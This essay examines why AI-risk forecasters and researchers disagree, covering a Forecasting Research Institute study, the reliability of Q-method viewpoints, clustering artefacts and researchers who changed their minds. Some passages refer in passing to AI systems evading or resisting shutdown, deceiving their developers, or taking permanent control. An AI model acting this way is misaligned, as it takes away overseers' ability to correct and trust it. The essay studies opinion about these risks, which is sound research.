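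Participants also disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but another, Ume, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought an AI system that openly demonstrated these abilities would probably be aligned, since a misaligned one clever enough to succeed would hide them. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the abilities might exist "only barely". Two concerned participants thought evading shutdown was much harder than the other requirements. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong likewise objected that one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers to meet for models built to run on specialised hardware.

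The two camps found very different questions most informative. The concerned camp's included whether anyone will find a theoretical solution to alignment, while the sceptics' included whether forecasters will expect a technology capable of killing everyone. Each camp's most informative question for the period before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than simply copy it.

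Some popular topics had little effect on participants' estimates. The median participant in each camp would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required tests before companies deploy AI systems.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations about the years before 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. This is probably right, but the 5% figure is for a single question. They did not ask how people would react to several indicators at once, so a run of surprises might close much more of the gap. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher, because their current estimate would then have to be above 0.1%.

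Each camp had only 11 people, so chance also affected the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues say they kept the study small so that participants could engage deeply. They tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the same participants. The concerned camp's top few questions by value of information usually stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

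### Different expectations after 2030

Both camps thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

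The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and AI might take longer to learn physical skills than mental ones. Society might also decide against using powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned camp.

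The camps disagreed less when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes that AI, or people using it, might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being.

| When one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

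The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. From the last row, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 40% for the concerned camp and 30% for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the camps disagree less about the long run.

Part of the agreement comes from the wider definition, though, and whether that counts as agreement depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The concerned camp's final median was 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times as high for any of the bad outcomes by 2100. In percentage points, the gap was wider for the broader definition, at 27 points compared with 20. The two camps could also give the same total while fearing different outcomes. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned camp that human misuse of AI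 will make life miserable by 2100 (4% against 2%), but put the chance that AI intentionally causes extinction at about 0.02%, compared with 12%.

A question about economic growth shows that a belief can separate two camps without being a shared crux. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect.

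Two participants in the concerned camp had opposite reasons. Vincent thought AI systems capable of producing such growth would have a lot in common with dangerous ones, and would put the risk at 60% if it happened. Stella would put it at 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so a "yes" would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Settling the question was therefore expected to widen the gap between the camps.

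The definition of catastrophe drew the most detailed criticism. A commenter on the EA Forum thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI. For example, AI systems could take permanent control while the economy booms and many people survive. One concerned participant's estimate fell from 65% to 55%, partly because they gave more weight to takeovers without extinction.

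The authors replied that they had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find one that judges could apply. Their concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. The authors had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the camps were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. The gap therefore doesn't depend on whether a few people survive, but this question would also miss a takeover that left most people alive. The authors agreed that future studies need a better question about AI control of resources and power.

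### Different ideas of good evidence

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics applied the label to the claim that humanity will die out soon after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned camp applied it to the claim that people will keep thriving alongside something smarter than themselves, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned camp also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics thought such arguments rarely predict the future.

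A forum reader questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. If concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may just be defending a conclusion they already hold. Another reader thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their general preferences. Rosenberg and colleagues say they want to find out whether the same difference appears in other debates. Without that evidence, "worldview" mostly describes how the two camps argued about AI.

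### Do people change their minds as they predict?

The scores are useful only if people would react as they said they would, and one result casts doubt on this. The institute asked participants how they would react if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. When the institute asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, so the disasters now lowered their estimate of the risk instead of raising it.

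Concerned participants often predicted that particular AI policies would make little difference to their risk estimates, and events during the project tested those predictions. One participant's estimate fell from 60% to 30%, partly because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent and that little is known about how accurate such conditional forecasts are.

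They also point out that two people may imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory test that barely meets the question's criteria. The two might react the same way to the same real event.

At least one indicator seems to have been met by late 2026, because OpenAI's AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem fits the question about famous mathematics problems. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned camp 10%, so the result doubles the odds in the sceptics' favour. This evidence is modest because the forecasts were made in ten minutes, and the tournament's mathematics questions pointed the other way.

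The solution is a poor test of whether people change their estimates as they predicted, because neither camp expected to react much. With or without it, the median sceptic would put the risk at about 0.1% and the median concerned participant would put it between 20% and 24%. Ordinary changes of mood could hide a difference that small. A finding by METR would be a better test, if the institute then asked the same 22 people for new estimates. Several other indicators, including average US growth and the future opinions of superforecasters, cannot resolve until 2030.

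The project also provides little direct evidence about disagreement among alignment researchers, because most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. But the concerned camp's final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and its members' answers are available under aliases in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data. Anyone could use these answers to calculate which indicators would narrow the gaps within the camp's 55 possible pairs of members, though some of those members were generalist researchers too.

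## Whether the groups found are stable positions

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its worried and sceptical camps because they disagreed, so unsurprisingly they still disagreed eight weeks later. Groups that emerge from people's answers, like Field's two worldviews or the viewpoints in a Q study, need more testing. The same people might answer differently next week, or divide along other lines if they ranked different statements. Other people might also divide differently. Even a group that passes these tests could break up as AI changes.

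### Asking the same person again

Q researchers usually test consistency by having two to six people repeat the sort, and they count an average correlation of 0.7 or more between the two sorts as reliable, according to *A Study on South Korean College Students' Perceptions of Gratitude* (Lee and Kim, 2023). In that study, three people repeated the sort after a week, and Lee and Kim accepted the average correlation of 0.682 as close enough. *Perceived cardiovascular disease risk among multi-ethnic postmenopausal women residing in Korea* (Lee, Park and Park, 2026) reports a correlation above 0.80 for five women who repeated the sort after a week. *Viewpoints about collaboration between primary care and public health in Canada* (Akhtar-Danesh, Valaitis and colleagues, 2013) relied on earlier studies that had found correlations of 0.80 or higher.

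The average of 0.68 is weak evidence, because two people at 0.85 and one at 0.35 would also produce it. It is also below the 0.8 assumed in the standard formula for a viewpoint's reliability. With 0.68, the reliability of a viewpoint defined by two people falls from 0.89 to 0.81, and the standard error of its statement scores rises from 0.33 to 0.43. One of Lee and Kim's five types had only two members.

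A few studies have found more consistency. Fairweather (1981), in *Reliability and Validity of Q-Method Results*, cites one in which people's sorts correlated above 0.95 after one and two weeks. He also mentions a single person who sorted 90 items again after eleven months, with a correlation of 0.81.

A one-week retest measures noise, such as careless placements and near-ties between statements. It is too short to show how opinions respond to a year of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's importance halved in nine months. To separate noise from real change, researchers would need to retest after both a week and a year. If sorts correlated at 0.8 after a week and 0.6 after a year, the correlation between people's underlying opinions a year apart would be about 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. People may remember where they put the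 cards a week earlier, though, which would make the one-week correlation too high and their opinions look less stable than they are.

A high correlation can also hide an important change. Suppose Omar sorts 48 statements on a grid from −4 to +4 whose columns hold 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 statements. A year later, he swaps "Governments should pause AI development", which was at +3, with a statement at −1 and changes nothing else. His two sorts correlate at 0.93. By the usual standard he is extremely consistent, although a policy he had ranked near the top is now below the middle.

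It is just as hard to tell whether someone has moved away from a viewpoint. In *Measuring Changes in Loadings*, the loading of one person's self-description fell from 0.74 to 0.64 over a series of sorts between July and September. With 48 statements, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.11, so the drop could easily be chance.

### New people and new statements

Fairweather ran one of the more thorough tests, with private forest owners in the Missouri Ozarks. An earlier researcher had found three types of owner there. One or two years later, Fairweather recruited different owners from the same area, reworded 17 of the 60 statements, and also found three types. In both studies, one type cared most about the forest's beauty and preservation, one combined woodland with cattle, and one focused on timber.

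The match was weakest for the cattle owners. Fairweather added up the scores this type gave to the statements about each management objective.

| Objective | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timber production | 13 | 32 |
| Wildlife and recreation | 15 | 20 |
| Grazing | 15 | 19 |
| Preservation | 17 | 7 |

For this type, preservation went from first place to last and timber from last to first, though Fairweather called the differences minor. The type was still set apart by its positive score for grazing, which the other two types scored below zero both times, but much of the rest of its profile changed. Studies of alignment researchers might similarly keep finding a group that fears deceptive AI, but with different opinions about research each time.

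Fairweather also had seven of the original owners sort the new statements. Five still loaded highest on the same type. The other two loaded highest on a different type but kept a significant loading on the old one. He had picked these seven because they were clear examples of their types, so two out of seven is a lot of movement.

In *The Issue of Generalization in Q Methodology*, Thomas and Baas (1992) compared studies of the same topic that used different people and statements. In their first study of opinions about Ronald Reagan, 75 people sorted 56 statements. In the second, 47 others sorted 60, including some mixed or neutral ones, in case leaving these out had hidden a third view. Both studies produced one hostile and one admiring viewpoint, and Thomas and Baas considered the two pairs virtually indistinguishable. For George Bush, each collected statements without knowing what the other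 was doing, and they again report a good match. Expositor's *Reliable Schematics* describes two studies of abortion that also found the same viewpoints with different statements and participants.

These results are encouraging, but people take familiar sides on presidents and abortion, and almost any set of statements would reveal them. Thomas and Baas also judged the matches themselves, and they discarded a third factor from the first Reagan study as "non-meaningful". For AI risk, a second team could write its own statements without seeing the first team's results, and outsiders could try to match the viewpoints the two teams found. If about 20 people sorted both sets, the teams could also check whether people who sorted one set similarly did the same with the other.

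### Reusing the sample

A second study is expensive, so researchers often test the sample they already have. Zabala and Pascual applied their resampling method, the bootstrap, to nine people's rankings of 33 statements about democracy. Seven of the nine people defined the same viewpoint in at least 83% of 2,000 resamples. The other two did so in only 72% and 59%, so their group membership was much less secure, which you couldn't see from a list of members.

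Zheng and colleagues left out one person at a time, which helps find individuals who strongly influence the result. It is a weaker test of whether a viewpoint would recur, because any two of their reduced samples had 33 of 34 people in common.

Neither method can supply opinions that nobody in the sample held, and drawing more resamples doesn't make up for having too few respondents. *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria* used 5,000 resamples from 20 respondents, but Zabala and Pascual's simulations suggest that the bootstrap becomes highly accurate only with about 45 or more respondents.

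Zabala and Pascual also extracted three factors from every resample and matched them to the original three, so their results couldn't show that there were two viewpoints or four instead. An analyst could run a parallel analysis on each resample and report how often it keeps three factors.

### The same factor with a different meaning

A factor can recur in a new group and still mean something different there. When safety researchers rate the statement "AI systems will deceive their developers", they may think of laboratory tests in which a model hid something. Other academics may picture a machine with human motives. Statisticians call the absence of such differences measurement invariance, and they test for it by adding a term to the equation for factor analysis:

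$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the expected answer to item *j* from someone whose level on the factor is zero. The researcher checks, in order, whether the two groups have the same items on each factor, equal loadings $\lambda_j$, and equal $\tau_j$. Suppose a safety researcher and an academic are equally concerned about AI, but $\tau_j$ is 3.5 for safety researchers and 2.5 for academics. Their expected answers will differ by one point, and a survey report would present this as a difference in concern.

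Field compared averages from seven safety researchers, far too few for these checks. Sandbrook and colleagues had enough conservationists to split them randomly into thirds, and this showed that the main factors were not a product of chance. But each third had roughly the same mix of regions, so the split couldn't show whether the factors meant the same thing in Africa as in North America.

### Three groups from a smooth spectrum

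Finding the same groups again doesn't prove that they exist, either. Suppose researchers are spread evenly from 0 (no concern about AI) to 100 (extreme concern), and an analyst uses k-means, a common clustering method, to sort them into three groups. The program starts with three centres, say 10, 50 and 90, and assigns each person to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, which gives 15, 50 and 85, and repeats both steps until the centres settle at about 17, 50 and 83, with boundaries at 33 and 67.

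This procedure doesn't check for a gap at 33 or 67. The groups still account for 89% of the variance in concern, which looks impressive. A large new sample from the same spectrum would produce nearly the same groups, so the analyst could call them optimists, moderates and pessimists and report a successful replication.

Artificial boundaries also make changes of mind hard to measure. A person who moves from 32 to 35 changes groups, while one who moves from 35 to 65 doesn't. If everyone became 5 points more concerned, about 10% would cross a boundary. But if the analyst reran the program on the new answers, the boundaries would shift too, and almost nobody would seem to have moved. Reporting how far each person moved on the original scale avoids both problems.

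### A later date

A viewpoint can last even if some of the people who hold it change their minds. Davies and Hodge (2012), in *Shifting environmental perspectives in agriculture*, had a group of UK farmers sort statements in 2001 and again in 2008. The viewpoints from 2001 still covered the range of opinion in 2008, but some farmers had changed viewpoint, mostly away from environmental concerns and towards production. Similarly, in the surveys of philosophers, a total could stay stable while people switched in both directions.

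Viewpoints can also disappear between studies. Fairweather describes a 1967 study of the Vietnam War that found one viewpoint in favour of the war and three against it. A similar study a year later found only two against, and the remaining viewpoints were more sharply opposed. The researcher attributed this to polarisation, but Fairweather points out that this assumes the method would have produced the same result twice if opinions had not changed.

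The closest comparison for AI comes from Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They interviewed AI professionals before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They also analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. They describe three debates:

- **Method:** whether experts build AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from data and computing power
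- **Mind:** whether an AI system is a tool or more like a coworker
- **Morality:** whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

These are debates rather than groups, and a person could take any combination of sides. The second debate resembles the contrast between Field's tool and agent worldviews. Field used different people and a different method, so the resemblance is some evidence that the contrast doesn't come only from Field's nine statements. But the contrast was already common in writing about AI, so both teams could have picked it up there.

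People's feelings about the pace of change shifted most clearly between the two waves. Many already found it hard to keep up in 2021, and by 2023 the complaint was stronger and more common. One manager working on AI policy had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". Other opinions lasted, such as the view that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

Only 13 people took part in both waves, and Anthis and colleagues don't report how many of them changed sides in any debate. The other 14 people interviewed in 2023 were also invited in 2021 but didn't take part then, so the surge of interest in AI may have brought in a different kind of person. The interview topics also changed, because the team drew them from current news and tweets.

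Even a direct comparison of one person's statements over time can be ambiguous. A salesman called Simon (a pseudonym) said in 2021 that nobody has full accountability for an AI system, and in 2023 that a computer is only as biased as its data. He may have changed his mind about who is responsible, or he may have held both opinions all along. The participants were mostly managers, data scientists and engineers whom the team found through LinkedIn, so their answers are weak evidence about alignment researchers.

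### Researchers who changed their minds

Several prominent researchers have changed position and explained why. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. One of his reasons was that copies of a digital model can share what they learn, while brains can't. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, became much more worried the same year, after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2023, he told the US Senate that human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

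Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had proved theorems about why AI systems might seek power, became more sceptical about AI risk. In July 2022, he argued that the reward used in training shapes an AI system's behaviour but need not become its goal. By March 2024, he was arguing that many common arguments for an AI catastrophe are wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind much earlier. Around 2000, he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and do it. In essays from 2008, he called this a serious mistake.

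The belief that advanced AI was far away seems to have been a crux for Hinton and Bengio. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same new systems and remained unconvinced, so that belief can't have been everyone's crux. Turner and Yudkowsky changed their minds mainly because of arguments about what AI systems would want. Like the British farmers, Hinton, Bengio and Turner moved to views that other people already held, while Yudkowsky did more to create the position he moved to.

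These cases can't show how often researchers change their minds, because those who don't rarely make the news. Measuring that would require choosing a group of researchers in advance and surveying all of them regularly.

### Do labels harden the groups they name?

Some groups may be stable partly because people have given them names. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) discusses the supposed conflict between the "Ethics" camp, whose members care about harms AI already causes, and the "Alignment" camp, whose members fear losing control of it. The conflict became more visible in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and critics objected that it put speculative risks ahead of existing harms.

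Bristow and colleagues worry about "ideological sorting", in which opinions get forced into mutually exclusive groups. As sorting increases, fewer people share views with both sides, so each side has fewer members who can explain the other. That makes stereotypes easier to believe, which could push people further into their own camp. Bristow and colleagues therefore advise readers who are short of time to skip the description of the stereotypes and go straight to the debunking.

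*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that such narratives also narrow the choice of policies. It compares three texts: one by MIRI on existential risk, a manifesto by Marc Andreessen for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on existing harms. It claims that each narrative treats AI's course as predetermined and so leads to an extreme, whether centralised control, no regulation, or the belief that reform is futile.

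Oldenburg and Papyshev's own reading of the texts doesn't entirely support this. They describe DAIR as treating AI as something people can reshape or reject, and MIRI as calling for an international "off switch". Choosing one text per group also makes each group look more uniform than it is, since MIRI represents only one of Ngo's five clusters. They call their analysis a snapshot, and it doesn't test whether the narratives changed any government's decision.

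Bristow and colleagues take the idea of sorting from research on political conflict but don't measure it among AI researchers. It should be measurable, because if people are sorting themselves into camps, the correlations between their opinions on different issues should rise over time. To test whether labels contribute, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents that the questions distinguish two named camps, and see whether that half gives more one-sided answers. If it does, repeated surveys that name the camps may be helping to create the stability they measure.

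People who make typologies can reply that a good one also shows who doesn't fit. Some of Aaronson's readers, for example, agreed with each camp on different points, and Holmes and colleagues' Q study revealed the market sceptics. Bristow and colleagues similarly list what Ethics and Alignment share, including support for regulation and a belief that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough. They also list disputes that don't reduce to two camps, such as whether openly available models will pose a significant risk.

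This reply seems right, provided the researchers publish the mixed cases. Akhtar-Danesh and colleagues left two of their 25 participants out of further comparisons because those two fitted none of the three viewpoints. Such exclusions are normal in Q methodology, but publishing every participant's loadings would let readers see these cases too.

The groups found also depend on the questions asked. Anthis and colleagues' participants tended to stress either AI's benefits or its risks when they discussed morality. But when Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, many researchers gave both good and bad outcomes a real chance. Some of the apparent sorting may come from what people choose to emphasise in conversation.

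### When a cluster counts as a position

Suppose a study finds a group of alignment researchers who think alignment is very hard, want a pause, and doubt that experiments on existing models will help. Before anyone calls this a position, another team should find the same group using different participants and its own set of statements. The evidence for a separate camp would be stronger if fewer people fell between this group and its neighbours than inside it. Without such a gap, the label could still be useful as a name for part of a spectrum, like "tall".

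A group could represent a stable position even if its members changed, because individuals can change their minds without the position disappearing. Some of the group's opinions could change too. For example, someone who saw little value in experiments on GPT-3 might reasonably see more value in experiments on a much more capable system.

The links between the beliefs should last, however. If members support a pause because they think alignment is very hard, those who come to think it is easier should become less keen on a pause, unless they have found another reason for one. Researchers could check this by surveying the same people every year and asking those who changed their minds why. If many members stopped supporting a pause while remaining just as pessimistic about alignment, and nothing else explained the change, the two opinions probably happened to be popular with the same people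 at the time of the first survey.
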